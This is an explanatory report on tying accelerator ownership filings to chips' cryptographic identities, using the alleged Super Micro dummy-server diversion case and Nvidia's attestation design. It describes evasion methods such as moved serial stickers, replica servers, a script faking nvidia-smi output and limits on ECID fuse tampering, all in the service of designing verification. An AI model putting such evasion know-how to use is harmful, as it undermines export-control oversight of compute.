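# Binding ownership filings to the cryptographic identities of AI accelerators

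## Why a serial number on paper does not identify a chip

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU), are processors built for training and running AI models. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since 2022, and enforcing such a rule requires some knowledge of which accelerators exist and who has them. Two kinds of evidence can help. An ownership filing is a report to a government or another record-keeper of who holds a chip or who has received it. An attestation is a fresh message, signed by the chip with its own secret key, that proves the chip's identity and reports its state. Binding the two means linking an entry in a filing to one particular chip's key in a way that an outsider can check. Most tracking today relies on paperwork and labels, and a criminal case in New York gives a good idea of how far those can be trusted.

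### The Super Micro dummy servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people with ties to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The allegations are in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

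Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, order servers as though for its own use. Many of the servers went from assembly in the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

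Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had the data-centre space for everything it was buying. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly stocked a rented warehouse with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. They allegedly staged thousands of these over the whole scheme. The compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, but these were replicas if the prosecutors are right.

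Some of the same dummies reappeared in December 2025, when the US Department of Commerce sent an officer to check on Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say surveillance footage of the preparations shows Sun and another broker unboxing the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and affix labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the replicas, and repacking everything in Super Micro's own cartons. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered questions during the visit while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* recounts from the indictment that the officer never saw the actual servers, which had already left for China.

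Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea does not prove every detail of the indictment or establish the guilt of the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial was reported to start in March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*), though EconoTimes more recently gave 3 May as the next court date. Super Micro itself faces no charges, and an investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

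On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in the case unsealed a superseding indictment, a new version of the charges, which adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of the company Megaspeed and its customers.

The stickers are the most relevant detail for anyone designing a chip registry. The Justice Department's March release leaves open where they came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, covering the unsealing for Reuters, wrote that the labels and serial numbers had come off the real machines. If so, the numbers in the warehouse were ones Super Micro had issued to servers it had sold. Numbers on new labels printed from a packing list would also have matched. Either way, an officer could have carefully checked line after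 line of the invoice against the labels and found no discrepancy, even with the real machines in another country.

In a separate case in Houston, prosecutors allege the reverse, that a US warehouse stripped the Nvidia markings, including the serial numbers, from real goods and relabeled them as SANDKYAN, a brand that did not exist. Both schemes work because a label can be separated from the chip it describes in a few minutes with household tools.

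### Die, package, board and server

Even if everyone were honest, the stickers would have a second problem. They carried the serial numbers of servers, while export controls depend mainly on the chips inside. Four layers of hardware are relevant to this problem.

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Factories make many dies at once on a round wafer, then cut them apart.

A package is the sealed component that holds one or more dies and their memory. It is the flat square on a computer's motherboard that people call "the chip". An H100 package holds one GPU die, and a B200 package, from Nvidia's next generation, holds two.

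A board is the card or module that the maker solders the package onto, and it plugs into a server. The graphics card in a gaming PC is a board, and its owner can easily move it to a friend's PC.

A server is a complete computer, with power supplies, fans, ordinary processors and several accelerator boards in a metal chassis. In the gaming comparison, it corresponds to the whole PC.

The indictment concerns servers with H100, H200 and B200 accelerators, and servers of this class commonly hold eight accelerators each. A chassis with eight B200s contains eight boards, eight packages and sixteen GPU dies, and the serial number on the chassis identifies none of them. A technician can move a board to another chassis during a routine repair. Moving a package to another board takes specialist soldering equipment, and nobody in ordinary commerce removes a die from its package and reuses it. So a filing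 that lists chassis numbers can be accurate on the day of sale and wrong a month later, even if nobody lied. The makers also assign numbers to the parts inside, including one burned into the die itself (the ECID, or electronic chip ID), but any person or program that reads such a number can copy it, and cryptography can provide an identifier that is harder to copy.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

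A key pair is two very large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps one secret and shares the other, called the public key. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public key. People who log in to a bank with a passkey use such a pair. They keep the secret key, typically on their phone, and the bank stores the public key.

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. A phone runs this check before installing an update and rejects the file if the manufacturer's signature does not match. Unlike a serial-number sticker, which can be moved to another chip, a signature copied onto a different message fails the check.

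A hash is a short number of fixed length computed from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. Websites often show a program's hash beside the download link so users can check that the file arrived intact. Chip records can use the hash of a public key as a compact name for that key. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the name is 64 characters long.

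A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. It works much like a passport, whose name and photograph a border officer accepts because the officer trusts the office that issued it. Each accelerator has a device key, a secret signing key unique to it. The manufacturer acts as the issuer by signing a device certificate for the matching public key.

Anyone who can use a chip's device key can claim that chip's identity, just as anyone holding its serial number sticker can. The key therefore protects against impersonation only as well as the chip prevents the key from being extracted.

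### What it takes to compare a filing with an attestation

Vehicle registration is a familiar model for an ownership filing. The registry lists an identification number and an owner, the car has the same number on a plate, and a police officer compares the two. A filing for an accelerator would also pair an identifier with a holder, but a person or company makes that filing, and it can be mistaken or false.

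In an attestation, the checker sends the accelerator a new random number, and the accelerator returns a reply that includes the number and is signed with its device key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The reply also reports the device's state, such as the version of its built-in software. A dummy server has no device key, so it cannot produce a valid reply.

To use this check in the warehouse, the officer would have had to ask for some of the servers to be unpacked, plugged in and switched on, and to make sure that the reply came from the machine in the room and not over a network from China. But only a modest number of servers would need testing. If every server is a replica, testing one is enough to detect it. If only one in ten is a replica, a random sample of 29 will include at least one with a probability of about 95 per cent, since the chance of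 missing them all is 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5 per cent.

A well-funded smuggler could respond by borrowing genuine servers for the day. The borrowed machines would all attest successfully because they are real. The officer could detect the loan by checking whether these are the machines Company-1 bought, but that requires a list of its purchases that identifies each machine in terms that can be matched against the signed replies.

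A filing and an attestation can be compared only if they share an identifier or a trusted table translates between their identifiers. Suppose a filing lists pairs (*i*, *h*), where *i* is an identifier and *h* a holder, and an accelerator's signed reply contains an identifier *j*. If *i* and *j* are the same kind of number, the checker finds the row where they are equal and reads off the holder. If *i* is a chassis number and *j* is the hash of a public key, the checker cannot match them directly and needs a trusted table *T* that converts each *j* into the corresponding *i*.

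In practice that table may have to come in two parts from two companies. The accelerator's maker knows which device key sits on which board, because it certifies the key and assigns the board's serial number. The server's builder knows which boards went into which chassis. With both lists, a checker can trace a key to its board, then to the chassis and its line in the filing. The builder's list goes out of date the first time a technician moves a board. Both lists also have to be trustworthy, because anyone who can edit them can match a serial number to the wrong hardware, which prosecutors say Sun did with a hair dryer. Putting the device key's hash directly into the filing would make the table unnecessary, but sellers and buyers would have to record a 64-character string that appears on no label.

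Even a perfect match does not prove who owns a chip. The device certificate shows that the chip is genuine, since only the manufacturer could have signed it, and the device key shows which chip answered, provided that no other device has the same key. But nothing inside an accelerator changes when a company sells it. The buyer, a tenant or a thief would each get the same valid signature from it, so only a filing can supply the owner's name.

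In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that Company-1 did order and buy the servers, and that the lie was about who would end up using them. A filing that named Company-1 as the buyer would therefore have been true on the day of purchase, whichever identifier it used. The identifier starts to matter later, when an inspector asks Company-1 to produce what it bought. A replica with the right sticker may pass if the filing lists chassis numbers, but if it lists device keys, Company-1 has to produce the chips that hold them.

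## The identifiers on a die, a board and a server

A server with eight accelerators can contain about fifty numbers that might identify its hardware in a filing. Different companies assign them at different stages of manufacture, and most are not printed on any label. The main ones, from the silicon outward, are the ECID on the die, the device key, two numbers that driver software reports, the board serial number, the identities of the larger boards and trays that connect accelerators, and the chassis serial number.

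### The ECID

Chip factories process wafers in batches called lots, often of 25 wafers. An ECID usually records a die's lot, its wafer within that lot, and its column and row on that wafer. A decoded ECID might read "lot 48213, wafer 12, column 5, row 9". Two dies cannot come from the same spot on the same wafer, so the combination is unique as long as the factory does not reuse lot numbers.

Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* gives the layout of the identifier in one of the company's chips, which is not an AI accelerator. The company programs a 64-bit number into each die during its first test. Half of that number consists of ten bits of the lot number, six bits for the wafer and sixteen for the die's two coordinates. Six bits can distinguish 64 wafers, which is plenty for one lot.

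Manufacturers have their own reasons to track chips by ECID. If chips start to fail in customers' machines, the manufacturer may find from the ECIDs that they all came from the edge of one wafer. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) describes such tracking, from the wafer to the field, as essential for analysing failures.

The number is stored in one-time fuses, which are tiny conducting links on the die. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that test equipment breaks some of these links with a burst of current before the die leaves the factory. A broken link cannot be repaired by any electrical signal. In a typical design, an intact link reads as 0 and a broken one as 1.

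Someone who tampers with the fuses later can therefore turn a 0 into a 1, but not a 1 into a 0. For example, breaking more links can turn the four-bit number 0101 into 0111, 1101 or 1111, but not into 0110, because that would require repairing the last link. One ECID can be turned into another only if every 1 in the old number is also a 1 in the new one. For two random 64-bit numbers, each bit has a 3/4 chance of meeting this condition, so the chance that all 64 do is (3/4)^64, or about one in 100 million.

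Cankaya concludes, correctly, that an attacker could corrupt an ECID but could not set it to an arbitrary value. An attacker could still, in principle, give a die the ECID of another die, because ECIDs are not random and those of two dies from the same wafer differ only in their coordinates. For example, breaking one link turns column 5 (0101) into column 7 (0111), which is the column of a die two places away. A manufacturer can prevent this by also storing the number of zeros in the ECID, a technique known as a Berger code. Breaking links in the ECID reduces the number of zeros, while breaking links in the stored count can only increase that count, so the two no longer match. The manufacturer can also disable the programming circuit after the test. Companies rarely publish which protections a chip has.

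Restoring a broken link takes laboratory work on the bare silicon. Cankaya describes removing the package, cutting into the chip with a focused ion beam, rebuilding the circuit and resealing the package. Afterwards, an inspecting laboratory could look for damaged bonds or traces of acid, although Cankaya found no published demonstration of the acid test for this purpose. An attacker might manage the repair on a single accelerator, but repairing a shipment of thousands seems very unlikely.

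### Reading an ECID through the test pins

Engineers usually read an ECID through JTAG (formally IEEE 1149.1), a test port with four or five pins that lets them test a chip already on a circuit board. The 2013 edition of the standard, IEEE (2013), has a chapter on a register for the ECID. This register is separate from the older device identification register, which gives the chip's model and is the same for every copy. One retailer lists the 2013 edition as withdrawn since March 2024, but that doesn't affect chips that already follow it.

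An inspector would attach an adapter to the pins. The test circuitry is normally inactive. According to an overview from IEEE, the adapter activates it with signals on the clock and mode pins, then sends in an instruction one bit at a time. To read the ECID, the instruction is ECIDCODE, which Keysight's *New IEEE Standards for Board and System Tests* compares to asking for a serial number. The chip then sends out its ECID through another pin, also bit by bit, and the package stays closed throughout.

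The 2013 standard also lets manufacturers add fields to the ECID. According to IEEE-USA InSight, these can include the highest speed and temperature for which the chip qualified in testing. A buyer could compare those values with the markings on the package and catch a slow chip relabelled as a fast one.

Using this for accelerators has two practical problems. First, manufacturers often lock the test port on finished products because it can also give an attacker a way in, so an inspector might need the manufacturer's help. Second, the ECID is unsigned, so a cheap microcontroller soldered to the same pins could send any number its owner chose. Plausible numbers are easy to find because a standard wafer has room for only about sixty dies as large as the H100's, and anyone who knows one die's ECID and the format can guess the ECIDs of the others on the wafer.

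### What Nvidia, AMD and Google have documented

The existence of ECIDs on AI accelerators is mostly inferred. Cankaya argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the dies for Nvidia, AMD and Google, "in all likelihood" has a unique identifier on every chip and a record of them all. Cankaya bases this on the standard and common industry practice, as part of a proposal to protect those records against tampering, and cites no document from TSMC or the three chip designers. The inference is probably correct, since companies that sell such expensive chips have good reason to trace faults. But a government that wanted ECIDs in filings would still have to ask each company what format it uses and who can read the identifiers.

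Nvidia has documented in much more detail the numbers that its software reports. AMD's Linux driver also reports a unique ID for each recent GPU and, where the board stores one, a serial number. Google's accelerators, called TPUs, run mostly in Google's own data centres, and customers rent them without handling the hardware. TPUs presumably have a number on each die, judging by how chipmakers generally work.

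### The device key and the numbers from the driver

The device key also belongs to the silicon, and it is the only one of these identifiers that an accelerator can prove to a remote verifier.

The other numbers come from the driver, the software that lets an operating system use a piece of hardware. Nvidia's driver includes nvidia-smi, a command that lists the GPUs in a computer. In the command's manual, Nvidia describes the GPU UUID (universally unique identifier) as globally unique and immutable, and notes that it does not match any label on the board. The UUID is a string of letters and digits in five parts.

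The driver also reports a PDI, or Per Device Identifier, a 64-bit number unique to each GPU. It is available for GPUs from the Pascal generation of 2016 onward, according to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers. Nvidia's descriptions do not explain how the company derives the UUID or the PDI. One guess is that it bases them on the ECID, which would be a natural choice.

Counting UUIDs can also overstate the number of chips. The Multi-Instance GPU feature lets an administrator split one GPU into several smaller ones for different users, and each part gets its own UUID. An H100 can be split into seven parts, so a server with eight H100s could list 56 extra UUIDs, and a poorly written script might count them all as chips.

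Several other numbers in the driver's output describe a GPU's position. The PCI bus ID gives the connection the GPU uses, and the module ID gives its place on a larger board. A replacement GPU may well have the same two numbers, so neither is useful in a filing.

### The board serial number

Most people who handle accelerators use the board serial number. Nvidia (2023) has a customer guide to finding it. On a card such as the H100, a sticker near the metal bracket shows the number and a bar code. Nvidia promises that the sticker will be visible on every GPU. The sample serials in the guide have 13 digits.

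The same number can be read electronically on products with an inforom, Nvidia's name for a small memory on the board that stores configuration and state data. An inspector can compare this number with the one on the sticker, and a mismatch would suggest that someone has moved the sticker or altered the stored number.

Nvidia also describes the serial number as immutable, but the inforom that stores it is rewritable. The driver saves logs there during normal operation, and nvidia-smi has an error code for a corrupted inforom. The stored serial is therefore probably permanent only because Nvidia's software blocks changes to it, whereas the ECID is physically protected by blown fuses.

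Serial numbers are less dependable on gaming cards. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a contributor reported that GeForce cards always showed "N/A" for the serial number in outputs people had posted online. Other companies make many of these cards, and the contributor doubted that Nvidia coordinated serial numbers among them. Newer GeForce cards may differ, but a rule that covered powerful gaming cards would have to allow for missing serial numbers.

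### Baseboards, switch trays and chassis

In most eight-GPU servers from Nvidia's partners, the accelerators are modules that plug into one baseboard. The baseboard has its own serial number, which administrators can read through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for managing the server remotely.

Nvidia's guide includes two sample records from a BMC, one for a baseboard and one for a GPU module. Both show the serial number 0321719078904 and a production date of 1 April 2021. The repeated serial number is most likely a placeholder, but software that copied such fields into a filing would enter one number for two different objects. The baseboard's record also has a field for the chassis serial number, which is empty in the sample.

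The largest systems fill a whole rack, with accelerators on some trays and switches on others. The switch chips, called NVSwitches, carry data between the GPUs. Nvidia lists six components on a switch tray in its GB200 system that can sign messages about their own state: the BMC, a reprogrammable chip, the startup software of the tray's ordinary processor, two NVSwitches, and a security chip called a TPM. Each has a certificate from Nvidia, but the tray holds no AI accelerators. A registry that counted every valid Nvidia certificate as an accelerator would therefore count far too many.

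Nvidia has also set up a certificate authority called "VR NVL Switch Tray Identity" for its next generation of racks, and lists it under platform certificates. The name suggests that a whole tray, as well as the parts on it, will be able to prove its identity.

The server's builder, such as Super Micro or Dell, assigns the chassis serial number. It is usually on a sticker and in the server's management memory, and builders have tools to rewrite the stored copy after a repair. On systems with Nvidia Blackwell or later chips, the driver can also report a GPU's chassis serial number, slot and tray. This could help a company keep an up-to-date list of which board is in which chassis.

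| Identifier | Who assigns it, and when | Where it is | How people read it | Can it change? | Does the device sign it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECID | Chip factory, during wafer test | Fuses on the die | Test pins, if the maker leaves them usable | More fuses can break, but mending one means rebuilding the circuit | Not in a reading from the test pins |
| Device key | Accelerator's maker, during manufacture | Protected circuitry in the chip | The device certificate shows the public half; the secret half stays inside | Not in normal use | Yes, the chip proves that it holds the key by signing |
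| GPU UUID | Nvidia, by an unpublished method | Unpublished | Driver software | Immutable, according to Nvidia | Not in the driver's output |
| GPU PDI | Nvidia, by an unpublished method | Unpublished | Driver software | Nvidia guarantees only that it is unique | Not in the driver's output |
| Board serial number | Board's maker, at assembly | Sticker and inforom | Eye, bar-code scanner, driver software or BMC | The sticker peels off; the stored copy is immutable according to Nvidia, but the memory is rewritable | No |
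| Baseboard serial number | Baseboard's maker, at assembly | Memory on the baseboard | BMC | Probably, with factory tools | No |
| Switch-tray identities | Nvidia, which certifies a key for each component | Security circuits on the tray | A signed reply, through the BMC or the tray's own software | A new component brings a new key | Yes, each component signs for itself |
| Chassis serial number | Server's builder, at assembly | Sticker and management memory | Eye, scanner or BMC; also the driver on Blackwell and later | Yes | No |

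### Why a serial number on a screen is not proof

If the officer in the Super Micro case had asked for a server to be switched on and had typed the nvidia-smi command that lists serial numbers, the screen would have shown a few lines of plain digits supplied by the host computer. On a real server, each number goes from the board's memory to the driver, then to a software library, and then to nvidia-smi, which prints it. The driver, the library and nvidia-smi all run on the host computer, and its owner can replace any of them. A short script named nvidia-smi, running on an old PC with no accelerator, could print eight serial numbers copied from a packing list.

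Querying the BMC has the same weakness, since the owner also controls it. The BMC requires a password, but this shows only that the person making the query has permission, not which hardware is in the server. An inspector could defeat the simple script by starting the machine from a trusted disk, but the serial number would still be an unsigned value read from rewritable memory.

A signed attestation avoids this problem, but it does not contain the number on the sticker. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result that a checker receives. They include the GPU's model and a UEID (universal entity ID), which identifies the individual device, but no board serial number. Version 1.0 of the format also had the GPU's UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 do not list it. The GPU may not have signed every field, because the checking software assembles the result and can add information from elsewhere.

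The PDI may provide a partial link. In version 3.0, the result for an NVSwitch can include the PDIs of the GPUs connected to it, according to Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims*. That page expands PDI as "physical data interface", so it might not be the same number that the driver reports. If the numbers are the same, a checker could compare the eight PDIs in a server with a list from the seller. The checker would then know that the right group of GPUs was present, but not which UEID belonged to which PDI.

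### What counts as one chip

A filing has to count chips as well as name them, and chips, boards and servers do not match one to one. Nvidia deprecated the function in its driver library that finds a GPU by its board serial number, because one board can hold more than one GPU. On a board with two GPUs, the function only returns an error, according to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2022), which tells programmers to use the UUID instead.

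Such boards are now central to Nvidia's business. Grace-Blackwell, or GB, is Nvidia's name for its combination of a Grace processor with Blackwell GPUs. A GB200 board carries one Grace processor, which is not an accelerator, and two GPU packages, each with two large dies. One board therefore holds two accelerators, or four GPU dies.

A server with eight B200s is simpler but still has many identifiers. It has sixteen ECIDs, assuming one per GPU die, and eight device keys, assuming one per GPU. It also has eight UUIDs, eight PDIs and eight board serial numbers, and the baseboard and chassis have one serial number each. That makes fifty identifiers, not counting those of the switches, CPUs and network cards.

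The table below shows how many chips the owner would report under four possible rules, for this server and three other systems. The MI300X is an AMD accelerator with eight compute dies in each package. The GB200 NVL72 is a full rack with 18 server trays, each with two GB200 boards.

| What the rule counts | Eight H100s | Eight B200s | Eight MI300Xs | One GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 8 | 16 | 64 | 144 |
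| Packages | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Boards | 8 | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| Servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The rule would also need to say "compute dies" or something similar. A B200 package contains eight stacks of memory, and each stack has several dies. If the rule said only "dies", it would cover hundreds of them in a single server.

Whether chips are counted as dies or packages could decide whether a rule applies. Under an exemption for sales of fewer than 1,000 chips, a sale of 100 servers with eight B200s each would be exempt if the rule counted packages (800) but not if it counted dies (1,600). If the buyer and seller both file for the same sale, and the seller counts dies while the buyer counts packages, half of the chips will seem to be missing.

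Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs. The "72" in NVL72 is the number of GPU packages. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would count dies from then on, and it named its next rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, although that rack also has 72 packages. By January 2026, Nvidia had renamed it the Vera Rubin NVL72. A law that used the word "GPU" without defining it could have doubled in scope and then halved within a year.

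### Filing by die or package, or by board

The main argument for filing by die or package is that the identifier stays with the part that does the computing. If a repairer moves the package to another board, its device key and ECIDs go with it. The filing could also use the same identity that the chip proves when it signs a message, so no translation table would be needed.

The package is a better unit to count than the die. The dies in a package stay together, so they always have the same owner. Listing each die would give an MI300X eight entries and an H100 one, without adding any information about who has them. The manufacturer could still keep the ECIDs in its own records.

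But these identifiers are hard for most people to read. The driver's numbers and the public half of the device key are available only when the accelerator is running, and a server with eight modern GPUs can draw more than 10 kilowatts. A warehouse or customs shed would rarely have the power and cooling to start one server, let alone a truckload. A reseller may never open the boxes, and would then have to copy the identifiers from the manufacturer's list.

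Filing by board suits customs officers and warehouse workers much better, because they can scan the bar code on a loose board with the power off. The board is also the part that companies replace under warranty and sell second-hand, so their records probably list its serial number already. If the board is inside a server, someone has to open the chassis or trust the packing list, but this is still easier than starting the machine.

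A smuggler would exploit the weaknesses of board serial numbers. The sticker can be moved to a replica, the electronic copy has no signature, and a board keeps its serial number even if someone replaces the package on it. Counting boards would also understate the number of accelerators in a GB200 rack by half.

A filing could get most of both benefits by having one row for each package, listing the package's cryptographic identifier and the board's serial number. Warehouse staff would use the serial number, and an inspector with a running machine would use the identifier. The two GPUs on a GB200 board would have two rows with the same serial number. The seller would need to get each pair of numbers from the manufacturer, since no sticker shows both.

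## How an accelerator proves its identity with a secret key

The cryptographic identifier in such a row would come from confidential computing, a feature Nvidia built to protect customers' data. For example, a hospital that rents a GPU in another company's data centre may want proof, before it uploads patient records, that the chip is genuine and its software has not been tampered with. Nvidia's engineers first built a partial version for the Ampere generation, which could keep data secret but could not stop an attacker from altering it. They requested the hardware for a full version late in the development of the H100, and customers got early access in July 2023.

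Nvidia has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), pieced together much of the rest from patents, an Nvidia engineer's forum post, the open-source parts of the driver, and messages they intercepted on a server with H100s. The steps below follow their account of the H100.

### The key in the fuses

The factory burns the H100's device key, a secret number that Nvidia calls the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the die. The ECID is also stored in fuses, but test equipment can read it, while only a small security processor on the die can read the device key. Software on the server can request and receive a signature, but it never receives the key.

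In a conference talk, Nvidia named the FSP as the processor that handles attestation, but its patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia probably moved the job from one to the other, and point out that the choice makes no difference to security because both are inside the chip. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the silicon to get at the key directly, with a high chance of destroying the chip.

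Nvidia then signs a certificate for the public half of the key. For the switch trays in its racks, Nvidia says each manufacturing facility has its own signing authority, which certifies the devices made there. The H100's certificates include one for a "provisioner", which probably has the same role.

### Five certificates

A checker has no reason to trust a signing authority in a factory, so Nvidia vouches for it with another certificate, signed at a higher level of the company, and so on up to a single root key. The H100's chain has five certificates.

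| Certificate | Key that it certifies | Key that signs it | Where the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's root key | The root key itself | The checker's own copy |
| Model | Nvidia's authority for this GPU model | Root key | Driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual chips | Model authority's key | Driver |
| Device identity | The device key in the fuses | Provisioner's key | GPU |
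| Attestation | The attestation key, which signs reports | Device key | GPU |

Two of these certificates come from the driver, which runs on the owner's computer. This is safe because if the owner alters either one, its signature no longer matches. The root certificate, however, is signed with its own key, so an owner could invent a root key and use it to sign an entire false chain in which every signature is valid. Nvidia's verification software therefore ignores any root certificate that the driver supplies and uses its own copy.

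The last certificate in the table is there because the device key does not sign reports directly. When the GPU starts, it combines the fused secret with hashes of some of its firmware, the software built into a device, to produce an attestation key:

attestation key = *F*(fused secret, firmware hashes)

*F* is a one-way function that gives the same key whenever both inputs are the same, and an unrelated key if either changes. The device key then signs a certificate for that key. If an attacker finds a flaw in one firmware version and steals the attestation key, a firmware update gives the GPU a new one without changing the device key.

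Ordinary maintenance can therefore change the key that signs a chip's reports. Some of the H100's firmware comes bundled with the driver, so a driver update alone might change the key.

Nvidia makes a similar division in BlueField-3, a processor for network cards. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory stores the fourth certificate of that chain in write-protected memory. The chip generates the certificates below the fourth each time it starts and keeps them in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

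### The random number and the signed report

The checker's random number, called a nonce, reaches the GPU through the driver. Nvidia's format uses a 256-bit nonce, so the chance of picking the same one twice is negligible.

The GPU answers with a report in the format of SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for how devices identify themselves to a computer. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the GPU's firmware or configuration. It also has a block of metadata that includes the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The GPU signs all of this together with the nonce:

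signature = Sign(secret attestation key; nonce, 64 records, metadata)

The report contains little that identifies the chip that produced it. Two H100s with the same firmware and settings should have mostly the same hashes, and Gu and colleagues mention no chip or board serial number in the metadata. On Blackwell chips, judging by a copy of Nvidia's verifier code, the metadata also includes the name of the chip design, but all chips of that design share that name. A checker can tell one H100's report from another's only by the key that signed it and the certificates that come with it.

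Nvidia could probably add the board serial number to what the GPU signs. It leaves "instance-specific" measurements out of the reference files for its switch trays, which suggests that the trays already sign some measurements that differ from unit to unit. But the GPU would presumably read the serial number from the inforom, the rewritable memory on the board, so a smuggler who had rewritten that memory would get a valid signature on a false number.

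### Checking the report

The checker first verifies each signature in the certificate chain, up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, the result includes a warning.

Next, the checker uses the attestation certificate to verify the report's signature, and makes sure that the report has the right nonce.

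Finally, the checker compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and the VBIOS. A mismatch may mean that someone has tampered with the GPU, but it can also have an innocent cause. For example, some Hopper GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, which changes the values they report. Nvidia has warned that several drivers from its r550 series do not recognise the repair, so a repaired GPU fails attestation even though it is genuine.

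For a chip registry, the identity checks matter more than the state of the firmware. An inspector whose software shows only "passed" or "failed" could mistake a repaired H100 for a fake one. The current format reports the certificate status, signature, nonce and hashes in separate fields, so the inspector can see that the chip signed with the right key even when a hash doesn't match the expected value, although the mismatch still needs an explanation.

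According to Nvidia, its command-line tool can also verify evidence from a file, so an inspector could bring a nonce to a data centre, take the signed reports away on a memory stick and check them at the office. The inspector must choose the nonce, because otherwise the owner could hand over a file signed last year, before the chips were removed.

### What the result contains

After the checks, the verifier produces a token, a short file with the results. Nvidia runs a verifier as an online service and also supplies software that others can run. The verifier, not the GPU, signs the token, so if the owner of the chips runs the verifier, an inspector has to trust the owner's software. It is better to collect the original reports or get the token straight from Nvidia.

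Intel (2026) gives a sample token for Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Intel runs its own attestation service, which by default forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia and passes on the result. These are the most relevant fields for the first GPU:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ueid | 837261094523781640293857164029385710264938571204 | The individual device |
| hwmodel | GB100 | The chip design |
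| oemid | 5703 | The manufacturer: Nvidia's number in a public register of organisations |
| eat_nonce | dfd20f0d… (64 characters) | The nonce for this exchange |
| measres | success | The hashes match Nvidia's reference values |
| Expiry date of the device's certificates | 31 December 9999 | By convention, no expiry date |

The GB100 in the model field is the name of a piece of silicon that Nvidia uses in more than one product. The Hopper equivalent, GH100, is in the H100, the H200 and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. If the field contains GH100 for all three, an inspector cannot use it to tell an H100 from an H20, which the export rules treat very differently. The inspector would need a list from Nvidia that gives the product for each device.

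None of the three versions of Nvidia's format includes the board serial number, which is the most important omission for ownership filings. Only version 1.0 includes the GPU UUID, and in the copy of the verifier code, the UUID seems to come from a driver query rather than the signed report. If so, even a version 1.0 token would not show that the GPU had signed its UUID.

In versions 2.0 and 3.0, that leaves the UEID as the only field for the individual device.

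### Where the UEID comes from

The UEID comes from a token standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes most internet standards. In a presentation on an early draft, IETF participants described it as permanent, impossible to reprogram and unique across all devices from all manufacturers. It could be a random number of 128 to 256 bits, or it could build on an existing scheme, such as the serial numbers of mobile phones. Recipients are supposed to treat a UEID as opaque, which means comparing it with other UEIDs but not trying to interpret its digits.

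These properties would suit a chip registry well, but Nvidia's entire description of the field is "Universal Entity Id". That does not explain how the company derives the number or whether it stays the same when the firmware changes.

The sample UEID has 48 decimal digits, or about 160 bits. The usual standard for certificates allows serial numbers of up to 20 bytes, which is also 160 bits. If the sample's digits are realistic, the UEID could therefore be the serial number of one of the GPU's certificates, although some hashes are also 160 bits long.

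If the UEID is the serial number of the device identity certificate, it should last as long as the chip does, unless Nvidia issues a new certificate. If it is the serial number of the attestation certificate, a firmware update could change it and make filings that cite it out of date. Anyone with an H100 could check this in an afternoon by comparing the UEID with the serial numbers in the GPU's certificates before and after a firmware update. A government that wanted UEIDs in filings should ask Nvidia how it derives them and get a commitment that the method will not change.

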